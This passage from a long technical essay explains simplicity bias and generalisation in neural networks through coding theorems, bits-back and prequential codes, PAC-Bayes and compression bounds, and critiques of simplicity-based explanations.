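The constant c covers the instructions for counting and for building the code. Solving for P(f) gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + K(m) + c). This is the upper bound from the previous section, with a = 1 and the true Kolmogorov complexity instead of a stand-in.

Nobody could run a program that goes through every setting of a network's weights. The Boolean network of Valle Pérez and colleagues has about 2,000 weights, so at 32 bits each there are roughly 2^64,000 settings. The running time doesn't affect Kolmogorov complexity, which depends only on the program's length.

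The overhead K(m) + c is a more serious limitation. That network's most common function had a probability of about 1 per cent, so its code word takes about 7 bits. But the recipe also has to describe the network and the counting procedure. Any function of seven yes-or-no inputs can be written out directly in 128 bits, the length of 16 typed characters, and the recipe is unlikely to fit in that space. The theorem therefore tells us essentially nothing about this network. It becomes informative when writing out the function takes far more bits than describing the network, as with labels for many thousands of photographs. K(f) then has to mean the length of the shortest program that already has access to the photographs, since otherwise the description of the map would have to include them.

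The bound is only an upper limit, so it allows simple functions to be rare. The original coding theorem rules this out because its map is a universal computer fed with random bits, which can run any short program it receives. A network of fixed size cannot run every short program, and the bound would still hold for a network that could compute only constant functions.

### Continuous weights and the trouble with densities

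The recipe counts weight settings, which is impossible if weights vary continuously. Skalse gave this as a reason why the theorem does not strictly apply to neural networks, in the forum discussion of his 2020 post *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that computers store weights as rounded numbers, so the number of settings is finite in practice. Another commenter thought the theorem should carry over directly to continuous weights, using any code that comes close to Shannon's limit and letting the rounding become infinitely fine. Compressibility would then be essentially the same as the logarithm of the probability density.

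For functions on a finite set of inputs, the extension to continuous weights needs no density. P(f) is the total probability of a region of weight space, so it is still a number between 0 and 1 and has an ordinary code length. The only change to the recipe is to estimate the size of each region numerically instead of counting.

Applied to individual weight settings, the suggestion fails as it stands. A density is probability per unit of volume, and it becomes a probability only after multiplication by a volume. If the sender rounds each of d weights to a precision of ε, the message takes about

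−log₂ p(θ) + d log₂(1/ε)

bits, where p(θ) is the density at the weights θ. The second term grows without limit as the rounding becomes finer. Take a single weight with a value of zero, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The density there is about 0.40, so the first term is 1.3 bits. The message costs 8.0 bits at a precision of 0.01 and 11.3 bits at 0.001. If the standard deviation is 0.1 instead, the density is 4.0 and the first term is −2.0, and no message has a negative length.

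The density also depends on the units. If we record the first weight in units ten times smaller, its density at zero falls from 0.40 to 0.040, which adds 3.3 bits to the negative log density although the network has not changed. ReLU networks have a related problem even in fixed units. Suppose a hidden unit has no threshold and has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1. Changing them to 10 and 0.1 leaves the function unchanged, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. With standard bell curves for both weights, the density at the new setting is lower by a factor of about 10^21, or 71 bits. If compressibility were the same as log density, the second network would therefore be far more complex than the first, although they compute the same function.

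The probability of a region has neither problem. A weight with a standard deviation of 1 lies between −0.1 and 0.1 about 8 per cent of the time. In units a tenth the size, the standard deviation is 10 and the interval runs from −1 to 1, but the probability is still 8 per cent, or 3.7 bits. P(f) is the probability of the region containing every weight setting that gives f, including both versions of the ReLU unit. Expressing the same distribution in new units leaves P(f) unchanged, but drawing the weights from a wider distribution, as in the tanh experiments of Mingard and colleagues, changes it.

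The commenter added that entropy would become relative entropy in the continuous limit, which solves the problem of units. Relative entropy depends on the ratio of two densities at the same point. A change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Hinton and van Camp's method for transmitting weights relies on this cancellation.

### Sending the weights

People rarely know P(f) for a realistic network, so most measurements of description length have used codes for trained networks. In Blier and Ollivier's set-up, a sender has images with their labels, a receiver has only the images, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. Writing the labels out takes 166 kilobits for the CIFAR-10 training set and 199 kilobits for the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST.

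A two-part code first transmits the weights θ and then the labels with the help of the trained network:

L = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)

L(θ) is the number of bits needed to describe the weights, and p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ) is the probability the network assigns to the correct label of photograph i. The sum is the usual training loss for classification, measured in bits. Ordinary training therefore shortens the second part of the message but does not account for the length of the first.

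The first part is usually very large. One million weights at 32 bits each take 32 megabits, nearly 200 times as much as the CIFAR-10 labels written out plainly. Coarser rounding reduces the bits needed for the weights but makes the predictions worse, so an intermediate precision is best. A sender can also train the network only within a random low-dimensional slice of weight space, which the receiver can reconstruct from a shared random seed, and transmit the position within the slice. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues found in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) that about 2,900 numbers were enough for a small CIFAR-10 network. Blier and Ollivier calculated that these take 92.8 kilobits at 32 bits each, but such a network reached only 70 per cent accuracy, and the 92.8 kilobits don't include the bits needed to encode the labels.

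A trained network usually works about as well after small changes to its weights, so transmitting their exact values wastes bits. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp dealt with this in 1993, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. Their "bits-back" argument works as follows:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a prior α over the weights.
2. The sender trains a whole distribution β over weights, for instance a separate bell curve for each one, so that most settings drawn from β predict the labels well.
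3. The sender draws one setting from β. Instead of tossing coins to make this choice, the sender uses the bits of some other message that the receiver also needs.
4. The sender transmits the chosen setting using the code built from α, followed by the labels.
5. The receiver decodes the labels, repeats the training to obtain β, and works out which bits must have led to the chosen setting. The other message thus arrives for free.

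The net cost of the weights is the length of their transmission minus the bits that come back. For a single weight, let α be a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and β one with a standard deviation of 0.1, both centred on zero. At a precision of 0.001, the weight costs 11.3 bits on average and 8.7 come back. At 0.0001 the figures are 14.6 and 12.0. The net cost is 2.6 bits both times, because the precision cancels. In general it is the relative entropy of β with respect to α, written KL(β‖α), so the whole message takes

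KL(β‖α) + (average cost of the labels under β)

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple* thus gives a weight a description length that depends on how precisely the data determine it. A weight that the data leave free adds nothing to the total, since its β can equal its α. *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (2020) uses the same method to calculate the L(θ) term of a two-part code. Later work on degenerate regions, where many combinations of weights can vary together without effect, builds on similar reductions in description length.

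The length of the bits-back code is also related to the marginal likelihood. If β is the prior restricted to the weights that fit every training label, the labels need no bits and KL(β‖α) equals −log₂ P(S). No other β that fits all the labels gives a shorter code. Blier and Ollivier state more generally that the message is never shorter than the Bayesian code length, and equals it only if β is the exact posterior. The exact posterior cannot be computed for large networks, so in practice variational methods search for the best β within a convenient family. The lengths they produce are only upper bounds on the Bayesian code length.

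### Sending no weights at all

A prequential code, short for predictive sequential, avoids transmitting the weights. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same random seed. The sender encodes the first label with the network's initial prediction. Both sides then train on that label, the sender encodes the next one with the updated prediction, and so on. The receiver can always follow, because each prediction depends only on labels that have already arrived. The total is

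L_preq = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all earlier examples)

A learner that predicts well after few examples gives a short message. For a Bayesian learner, the prequential total equals the code length from the prior. In the toy case, the label 0 for A has probability 0.60 and takes 0.74 bits to encode. Given that label, the label 0 for B has probability 0.80 and takes 0.32 bits. The total is 1.06 bits, or −log₂ of 0.48, the function's prior probability.

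The code length of the true function therefore limits a Bayesian learner's total loss. Sterkenburg (2026) proves in *Solomonoff Induction*, a chapter on universal prediction, that a Bayesian mixture of predictors never accumulates more than −log₂ w bits of extra loss compared with any predictor with starting weight w. If the true function has a prior of 2^(−30), the learner's total loss is at most 30 bits, however many labels follow, so it can give the correct label a probability of one half or less at most 30 times.

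In practice, Blier and Ollivier retrained the network from scratch on growing blocks of data instead of after every label. Their comparison from 2018 is still a useful guide to how much the choice of code matters:

| Code | MNIST, kilobits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, kilobits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels written out | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
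| Compressed network | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Random slice of weight space | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational (bits-back) | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The entries marked "over" count only the weights. For the variational code, the paper's text gives slightly different figures (24.1 kilobits and 95.5 per cent accuracy on MNIST, and 61.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10), but they don't change the ranking.

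The prequential code needed about 0.9 bits per CIFAR-10 label, compared with 3.3 for writing it out. The network was large and accurate, so having many weights does not prevent compression. Even this total is probably higher than necessary, because the network predicted the earliest examples badly. Its predictions were better than guessing after about 1,000 examples, but the whole message became shorter than the plain list of labels only after 5,000. Blier and Ollivier reduced the extra bits spent on early examples by switching between models as the data accumulated.

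The variational code did much worse, even though variational training explicitly minimises its length. Blier and Ollivier suggest that the optimisation may have failed, that separate bell curves may match the true posterior poorly, or that the exact Bayesian code may itself be longer than the prequential one. If the exact Bayesian code were longer for the same network, SGD would be predicting the labels better than the Bayesian posterior does, and the prior alone could not explain SGD's success. The comparison cannot settle this, because the best variational results came from much smaller networks than the best prequential results.

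The length of a prequential code built on SGD depends on the whole learner, not just the prior. Blier and Ollivier got a shorter code from the same type of image network when they added both altered copies of the images and a step that normalises values inside the network. The code length can approximate −log₂ P(S) only to the extent that SGD behaves like the Bayesian learner.

More recent papers use the prequential code to estimate how much information a trained model contains. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) take the total length of the code and subtract the number of bits the labels would have needed if the receiver had started with the final model. Suppose a network needs 3.3 bits per label for the first 1,000 labels, 1 bit for the next 9,000 and 0.5 bits for the last 40,000, for a total of 32,300 bits. With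 the final model, all 50,000 labels would have needed 0.5 bits each, or 25,000 bits, so the estimate for the model is 7,300 bits. On a graph of the loss against the number of examples, this is the area between the curve and its final level.

Blier and Ollivier offered this subtraction only as an interpretation. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of it, in which the extra code length from predicting while still learning is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights. That description uses a code based on the distribution over trained weights that the learning algorithm induces on the given inputs. A model can therefore have a short description in this code because its learning algorithm readily produces it, even if it would take a long program to write down. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the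 prequential total as the information content of a data set, also relative to a learning algorithm.

### Objections to the Kolmogorov reading

Several commenters on the forum accepted the experiments but doubted that Kolmogorov complexity helped to explain them. In Rohin Shah's summary of the argument, probable functions are compressible, so they have short programs, and functions with short programs should generalise well. Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that one could make the same argument about any machine learning algorithm.

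Skalse agreed that the argument is very general but denied that it is empty, because it requires a simple, strongly biased map with plenty of redundancy, which not every learning algorithm has. He regarded it as formalising the intuition that a function occupying a large region of parameter space should have a shorter description, since many details of the weights are irrelevant to it. He also conceded that the argument does not identify the mechanism, since it applies equally to architectures that generalise quite differently. Shah accepted that the conclusion was probably mostly right because of the experiments.

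Shah seems to be right about the theorem. The network that Teney and colleagues built from adjustable frequencies has a short description, so the coding theorem applies to it too, yet it produced white noise with random weights and useless predictions after training. It differs from a ReLU network in the measured bias of P(f), which does not follow from the theorem. The theorem's generality still has some value, because it suggests why other methods with many more parameters than data, such as large collections of decision trees, can also generalise.

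Choosing the right code can also make any function look simple. A sender can give the one-bit word 0 to a highly irregular function, provided that the words for all other functions start with 1. The usual answer for Kolmogorov complexity is that switching between general-purpose programming languages changes a string's complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them. For short strings, this constant can be longer than the strings themselves. There is a better answer for neural networks, since the architecture and the distribution of random weights fix the code before anyone sees the data, so nobody can adjust it to make a particular function look simple.

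A code fixed in advance can still be a poor one. Suppose we add a last step to the seven-input network that flips its output on about half of the 128 input combinations, chosen once by tossing coins. The new network's prior is exactly as uneven as the old one, but the random pattern of flips now has the short code word that used to belong to "always 0", and "always 0" has become extremely improbable. The coding theorem still holds, because a description of the new map has to list the flips, which raises K(m) by about 128 bits. The argument therefore depends on the map being simple. Similarly, Skalse thinks the claim that simple functions have more redundant weight settings is probably true of neural networks, but notes that one can construct other parameterisations in which it is false.

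Another commenter objected to measuring complexity on finite lists of inputs because this discards the distances between inputs. If all labellings count as equally natural, any method that tends to treat similar inputs alike will seem to have a remarkable preference for simplicity. Even a perceptron tends to give many inputs the same label, because each weight pushes their sums in the same direction. To show what is lost without distances, the commenter imagined cutting a bell curve into a trillion pieces and scattering them along the number line. In basic information theory, both distributions have the same entropy. But if approximate values are good enough, the intact curve is far easier to transmit, because a small error in the message cannot cause a huge error in the value.

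Skalse replied that the discrete measures were only proxies for an ideal measure. Since different measures usually give similar rankings, he expected the pattern to hold for the ideal one too. The commenter answered that the rankings can disagree when one converts continuous inputs into a finite list. Because of this objection, the Boolean experiments' comparison with all 2^128 functions can explain why a network with thousands of spare weights does better than guessing, but not why neural networks do better than other methods that treat similar inputs alike.

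### Short programs that networks learn badly

Skalse gave the clearest examples of functions with short programs that occupy little of weight space. One is the identity function, which copies a string of bits from input to output. A fully connected network trained to copy odd binary numbers will not reliably copy even ones. Every odd number ends in 1, so the training data fit both copying the last bit and always outputting 1 there. Another is the function that recognises palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions.

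This is consistent with the finding that random perceptrons favour functions that copy an input, because those functions copy only one bit, while the identity function copies all of them. With five inputs and weights from a uniform distribution, a perceptron copies a given input with a probability of 1 in 3,840, which corresponds to 11.9 bits. The probability that five separate perceptrons, one for each output bit, all copy the right input is the fifth power of that, which corresponds to 59.5 bits. The number of bits keeps rising as the string gets longer, whereas the program "output the input" can stay the same length.

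The prior of a fully connected network also does not depend on the order of its inputs, because all the weights in a layer come from the same distribution. A network that connects each of 100 outputs to its own input therefore has the same probability, and so the same code length under the prior, as one that connects them in some scrambled order. A program for the scrambled version has to list the connections, which takes more than 500 bits for most orders, while a program for the identity needs only a few words. Similarly, the prior does not distinguish palindromes from strings in which arbitrary pairs of positions match.

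Skalse suggests that much research on architectures amounts to making more kinds of pattern easy for networks to represent, such as arithmetic relations. Loops are another example, since a network that passes its input once through a fixed series of layers cannot repeat a step as often as a problem requires, though a short program can. Networks that loop until they halt are more like ordinary programs. If their weights have fixed precision, the smallest number of non-zero weights needed to output a string equals the string's Kolmogorov complexity up to a logarithmic factor.

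No architecture can entirely remove the difference between the two kinds of simplicity. Sterkenburg gives an argument for this that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. It applies to any predictor that a computer can run, including a neural network together with its training algorithm and random seed. We can build a sequence of zeros and ones by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. In the predictor's own code, a million bits of this sequence take at least a million bits to encode. Yet a short program generates the whole sequence, since it needs only a copy of the predictor and the rule for choosing each bit.

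## From prior probability to error on new data

A prior that suits the data badly leads to bad predictions, and no prior suits all data. But a guarantee from learning theory holds for any prior chosen independently of the training data, even one that nobody believes. If a network drawn at random from the prior has a high enough probability of fitting the training set, then the networks that fit it make few errors, on average, on new data from the same source.

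### From counting functions to weighing them

The argument starts with a finite list of functions. A function that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs has a probability of 0.9^100, about 1 in 38,000, of labelling 100 random examples correctly. If the list contains 1,000 functions, the probability that at least one function this bad or worse fits all 100 examples is at most 1,000 times that, or 2.7 per cent. So if a learner finds a function on the list that fits, we can be 97 per cent confident that its error on new data is below 10 per cent.

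In general, let N be the number of functions, m the number of examples and δ the risk of an unlucky training set that we are willing to accept. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every function that fits has an error ε that satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m

For neural networks, N is far too large for the formula to be useful. The seven-input network can express almost all 2^128 functions. With 64 training examples, the formula limits the error only to 75 per cent, even if we leave out the δ term, whereas tossing a coin gives an error of 50 per cent.

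This calculation divides the accepted risk δ equally, so each function gets δ/N. We can instead give each function f the share δP(f). Then ln(1/P(f)) replaces ln N, and functions with a high prior probability get a tighter bound. But the prior probability of a single function is often tiny, because it is the probability of matching the function's labels on all inputs, not just those in the training set.

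The PAC-Bayes bound avoids this problem by limiting the average error of all the functions that fit, weighted by their posterior probability. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The size of the list then becomes 1/P(S), where P(S) is the marginal likelihood. A short proof for learners with zero training error goes as follows:

1. Give each function f a score. The score is 0 if f misses any training label and 1/(1 − ε_f)^m if it fits them all, where ε_f is its error on new data.
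2. The function fits a random training set with probability (1 − ε_f)^m, so its score averages exactly 1 over all possible training sets. The average score over the whole prior therefore also averages 1.
3. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can exceed 1/δ at most a fraction δ of the time. For all other training sets, the prior average of the scores is at most 1/δ.
4. Only the functions that fit contribute to this average, and their total prior probability is P(S). Their average score under the posterior is therefore at most 1/(δP(S)).
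5. The score rises more and more steeply with the error, so the score that corresponds to the average error ε is no larger than the average score. Hence 1/(1 − ε)^m ≤ 1/(δP(S)).

Taking logarithms gives the formula for the finite list with 1/P(S) in place of N. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a version with slightly larger correction terms, because they derive it from a theorem by John Langford and Matthias Seeger that also covers learners with training errors:

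−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

### From bits per label to a percentage

If we ignore the small correction terms, the bound depends only on how many bits the training labels take per example under the prior's code. With B = −log₂ P(S), it becomes

ε ≤ 1 − 2^(−B/m)

For 10,000 binary labels, this gives:

| P(S) | Bits per label | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2^-500 | 0.05 | 3.4% |
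| 2^-2,000 | 0.2 | 12.9% |
| 2^-5,000 | 0.5 | 29.3% |
| 2^-10,000 | 1 | 50% |

The last row describes unstructured guessing, where all 2^10,000 labellings are equally likely. Each labelling then has a probability of 2^-10,000, and the bound is 50 per cent, the same as chance. The correction terms matter little at this scale. With δ at 5 per cent, they raise the bound in the second row from 12.9 to 13.1 per cent.

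The true error is usually well below the bound. One likely reason is that B/m averages a Bayesian learner's loss over the whole prequential code, including predictions made after only a few examples, whereas the error on new data depends on how well the learner predicts after seeing all the examples.

### Estimating P(S) with Gaussian processes

A probability of 2^-2,000 is too small to measure by sampling random networks, so Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it using a neural network Gaussian process, which assumes infinitely wide layers. The outputs on any set of inputs then follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and the architecture determines their correlations. If positive outputs mean one label and negative outputs the other, P(S) is the probability that every output has the right sign. The probability that two outputs are both positive is 25 per cent if they are uncorrelated and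 43 per cent if their correlation is 0.9.

No such simple formula exists for 10,000 inputs, so they used an approximation called expectation propagation. To test the approach, they drew 10^7 random networks with two hidden layers of 784 units, recorded how each labelled ten MNIST digits, and found that the frequencies closely matched those of the Gaussian process. On 1,000 inputs, expectation propagation and an alternative approximation gave log probabilities within about 10 per cent of each other. However, expectation propagation seemed to overestimate probabilities, which would make the bound too low, so the published figures are estimates rather than strict guarantees.

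The main experiment used 10,000 training images from each of the data sets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. Valle Pérez and colleagues merged each data set's ten classes into two groups of five and trained with SGD until the networks fitted every label.

| Data set | Convolutional: true error | Bound | Fully connected: true error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
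| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds for the convolutional network imply that P(S) was roughly 2^-2,000 for MNIST and 2^-9,600 for CIFAR-10. The prior therefore shortened the description of the MNIST labels by about 80 per cent, but the CIFAR-10 description by only about 4 per cent. For the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the bound is worse than chance. According to the estimate, this network's prior made the true labels slightly less probable than coin tossing would, although the trained network labelled two thirds of new images correctly.

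The bound did better at predicting changes in error. As the researchers replaced more of the training labels with random ones, the true error and the bound rose together on all three data sets, while P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude. A bound based only on capacity could not predict this rise in error.

The results depend on the spread of the random weights. With a smaller spread for the fully connected network, the bound wrongly ranked MNIST as harder than Fashion-MNIST. Choosing the spread after seeing the results barely weakens the guarantee, since picking the best of 100 priors adds only about 7 bits to the 2,000. A bigger problem is that the chosen prior may not describe SGD. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the variance of the weights after training, and it was ten times smaller than the values they had used. With the measured values, the bound exceeded 50 per cent at every level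 of label corruption. They caution that the measured variance may not be the right one for the prior, but also suggest that SGD may favour better solutions than random sampling would.

The table compares a bound for guess and check with true errors from SGD, so the comparison also assumes that SGD finds functions in roughly the same proportions as guess and check.

### Bounds for a single compressed network

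Compression bounds avoid this assumption by certifying one particular network. If its description takes L bits under a code fixed in advance, the network has a prior probability of 2^(−L) under that code, however it was found. Compressed networks usually make some training errors, so these bounds use a different formula:

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

Here P(h) is the prior probability of the compressed network h. When the training error is zero, the square root makes this bound weaker than the formula for perfect fits. A network that takes 2,000 bits to describe and fits 10,000 binary labels gets a bound of about 26 per cent, twice the figure from that formula.

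In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds (better than guessing) for networks with many more parameters than training examples. Their networks were stochastic, with weights drawn from a trained distribution instead of fixed. For such a network, PAC-Bayes replaces ln(1/P(S)) with the relative entropy between the trained distribution and the prior. This relative entropy is the net length of the we/ights' description in Hinton and van Camp's bits-back message, so weights that tolerate large changes add little to the bound.

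Later work compressed ordinary trained networks. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) recounts that in 2019 Zhou and colleagues measured a network's complexity by its code length after reducing the number of trained weights or rounding them. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues trained networks within a random low-dimensional slice of weight space and rounded the coordinates. They used a prior proportional to 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is the network's Kolmogorov complexity, and replaced K(h) with the compressed file size plus a small correction. This can only overstate K(h), so the bound becomes looser but remains valid.

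### Language models

The formulas assume independent examples, but the words in a document depend on one another. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models by treating each document as one example. They combined the random slice with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, point out that language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. The bounds therefore required compressing the models by a factor of more than 100, so the guarantees were valid but applied to much worse models than people would use.

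A second paper from 2024 counted tokens instead of documents as examples. It bounds the average loss if each token were drawn again while the text before it stayed the same. Counting tokens gives far more examples but a weaker conclusion, since the bound covers new continuations of the training texts and not new texts.

Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bound and applied it to compute-optimal models, which achieve the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. Such models have about 20 training tokens per parameter. If each parameter is rounded to b bits, the complexity per token is C ≈ (b ln 2)/20, or about 1/9 for three bits. The bound on the loss is the training loss plus four terms. Finzi and colleagues illustrate their sizes for a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens, in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits):

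| Term | What it represents | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | complexity multiplied by the loss of random guessing | 1.22 |
| √(2C) | mixing in some random guessing, so that no token has a probability near zero | 0.47 |
| Rounding gap | extra loss from rounding the weights | 0.10 |
| Σ√C | variation in the loss from token to token, measured by Σ | 0.03 |

The total is about 1.8 nats, which added to a training loss of about 2 nats gives a bound of about 3.8 nats on the test loss. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, 3.8 nats to choosing among about 45, and the 11 nats of random guessing to choosing among 50,000. The bound is therefore far from vacuous. It is also far from tight, because the true gap between training and test loss is extremely small for models that see each text only once or a few times.

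They also evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, after rounding the weights to four bits. They left out the largest model because it did not round properly. Both the bound and the actual loss improved with model size. The bound improved because the terms for the rounding gap and the variation between tokens shrank. The two larger terms stayed the same because the ratio of parameters to tokens was fixed.

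The larger terms also shrink under a different measure of complexity. Finzi and colleagues estimated the information in each model from its prequential code and found that it grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. Four-bit rounding still gave better bounds at the sizes they tested, but they expect the prequential estimate to overtake it at 20 to 30 billion parameters. This estimate is less secure than a file size because it is a difference between two code lengths, and nobody could reconstruct the model from that difference.

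Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, constructed a code that does allow reconstruction. It sends instructions for retraining a model, called the student, with the help of a teacher model that only the sender has:

1. The sender and receiver start with identical students and the same random seed.
2. The student generates a numbered series of possible training batches. The receiver can produce the same series.
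3. The sender picks a batch by a rule that makes the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution, and transmits only its number.
4. Both sides train their students on this batch and repeat the procedure.

Sending the number takes roughly KL(Q‖P) bits, where Q is the teacher's distribution over batches and P is the student's. If Q and P agree, the message is almost zero bits long, however unpredictable the text is. One can find the code length without sending anything, by training the student on samples from the teacher and adding up the relative entropies. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

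For compute-optimal language models, this came to nearly one bit per parameter. At equal loss, larger models had shorter codes than smaller ones, despite having more parameters. Qiu and colleagues report the tightest bounds so far for models with billions of parameters, tighter than four-bit rounding would give even if the rounding caused no loss. As a rough guide to the effect of shorter codes, using one bit per parameter instead of three in the earlier illustration reduces its two largest terms from about 1.7 to 0.6 nats.

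The prior behind this code differs from the prior of random weights. The receiver reconstructs the student by running the training algorithm, so a student has a short code if training can reach it with little information from the teacher. A tight bound of this kind therefore reflects the biases of both gradient descent and the architecture, and we can't use it to separate the two.

The closest agreement between a bound and measured performance comes from fine-tuning. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied models trained on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics and programming. They compressed only the change to the weights and treated the pre-trained model as given. They trained a large teacher in the usual way, then trained a student to imitate it while adjusting very few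 numbers, in the extreme case only one, and rounded the result. The student's update was on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the student kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's performance.

The guarantee is much stronger when the update is small. Suppose there are 10,000 training problems, each marked right or wrong, and the model generates many answers to each. With δ at 5 per cent, an update of 100 bits gives a guaranteed accuracy about 6 points below the measured training accuracy. With an update of a million bits, the formula subtracts more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. In four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 per cent above that of the base model and within 6 to 11 per cent of the fine-tuned model's measured accuracy. But the description length does not include the base model, so the bound cannot explain why pre-training produced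 a model that needed so little adjustment.

### What a bound leaves unexplained

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi et al., 2022) gives bounds that explain why a network that fits the data and has a short description will probably do well on new data. The bounds don't explain why training found such a network, so whether they explain generalization, as the title claims, depends on whether the explanation must also cover training.

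Zhu and colleagues state that the bound depends only on the solution's prior probability and its performance on the training data, not on how the solution was found. They therefore use a large teacher to search for a good strategy and certify only the small student. The guarantee would be identical if someone had found the same student by trying updates at random. Finzi and colleagues similarly concede that their information estimate shows that language models have low complexity, but not why. The estimate takes the shape of the training curve as given, and a different curve would have produced a different estimate.

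The bound based on P(S) explains somewhat more, because it describes a procedure for finding solutions as well as the solutions themselves. If P(S) is high, guess and check will usually return a function that generalises, since functions with large errors make up only a small part of what fits the training data. Extending this explanation to real training requires evidence that SGD resembles guess and check.

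A loose bound also does not show that a network will generalise badly. The fully connected network that labelled two thirds of new CIFAR-10 images correctly had an error bound above 50 per cent.

### Why the data should match the prior

The theorem holds for every prior, but the bound is useful only if the prior gives the actual labels a high probability. Most labellings cannot have a high probability, because there are few short code words. Whatever the prior, at most one in 2^8,000 of the possible labellings of 10,000 inputs can get the 13 per cent bound.

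This is closely related to the no-free-lunch theorem, under which every learning algorithm has data sources on which it will probably do badly. In the simplest version, all 2^128 functions of seven yes-or-no inputs are equally likely to be the target. The training labels then carry no information about the labels of unseen combinations, so every learner gets half of those wrong on average. A network that does better than chance on simple targets must therefore do worse than chance on some others.

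Sterkenburg and colleagues do not think that compression bounds answer their objection to explanations based on simplicity. They accept that these bounds apply to individual models and can be non-vacuous. But such a bound is tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions under the chosen prior, so the explanation depends on an assumption about the learning problem. Lotfi and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real data sets, but Sterkenburg and colleagues think that this is what needs an argument.

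The proof supports their objection, because it doesn't use simplicity in the everyday sense. A list of 1,000 functions gives the same guarantee even if someone chose every function by tossing coins, as long as the list existed before the data. The theorem also applies to the network from the previous section whose last step flips its output in a random pattern, even though its prior favours labels that rarely occur in practice.

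However, the critics seem to somewhat overstate the contrast with classical theory. Low capacity guarantees a small gap between training and true error, but not that the class contains a good function. Similarly, the bound with unequal shares of risk holds for all functions at once and for any source of data, and the data determine only whether a function with high prior probability fits. Sterkenburg and colleagues themselves note that Wilson's version of this bound is essentially a classical method that accepts a worse fit in exchange for lower complexity. But a small class limits the gap before anyone sees the data, whereas with a prior over nearly all functions, we learn how good the guarantee is only after measuring P(S) or compressing the network.

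Such measurements can at least show whether the assumption holds in a particular case. A random labelling would essentially never have a probability as high as the one estimated for the MNIST labels, so those labels clearly match the prior. The evidence from the CIFAR-10 experiment is much weaker. Neither result explains why the labels match the prior.

Some have hoped that a universal prior would remove the need to ask which kinds of data a prior suits. Solomonoff's theory of prediction combines all computable hypotheses and, on its usual reading, gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Mingard and colleagues find the bias of neural networks qualitatively similar to this theory, but Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison explains much. The theory guarantees eventual success because it gives every computable hypothesis some weight, not because it favours simple ones, and any method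 that a computer can run loses this guarantee. With a suitable choice of programming language, any computable predictor also counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's. Sterkenburg regards the finding that a network's prior resembles a particular compression method as a starting point for asking which kinds of data that prior suits.

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several possible answers without endorsing any. One is that the world is simple, perhaps as a basic principle of inductive reasoning. They find this too general to be a credible explanation. Citing the success of machine learning as evidence that the world is simple would also be circular, because the principle was supposed to explain that success.

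Another answer is that people make data simple. Researchers decide what to photograph, which categories to use and which examples to keep, and these choices may leave patterns that a simplicity-biased learner can find. This is plausible for a dataset like CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, but less so for internet text, which is much less deliberately constructed.

The most modest approach is to look for the relevant structure one domain at a time. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Robert Batterman and James Woodward on natural images, which have characteristic correlations among many pixels and statistical patterns that follow power laws across scales. Batterman and Woodward argue that deep networks succeed on images because they are well suited to finding this kind of structure. Such an account can be tested, and it fits the evidence that ReLU networks do well on images but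 fail on some arithmetic tasks. But accepting it means giving up the idea of a general preference for simplicity that helps everywhere, and the structure it identifies may not be simple in any ordinary sense.

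## Whether gradient descent finds functions in proportion to their probability

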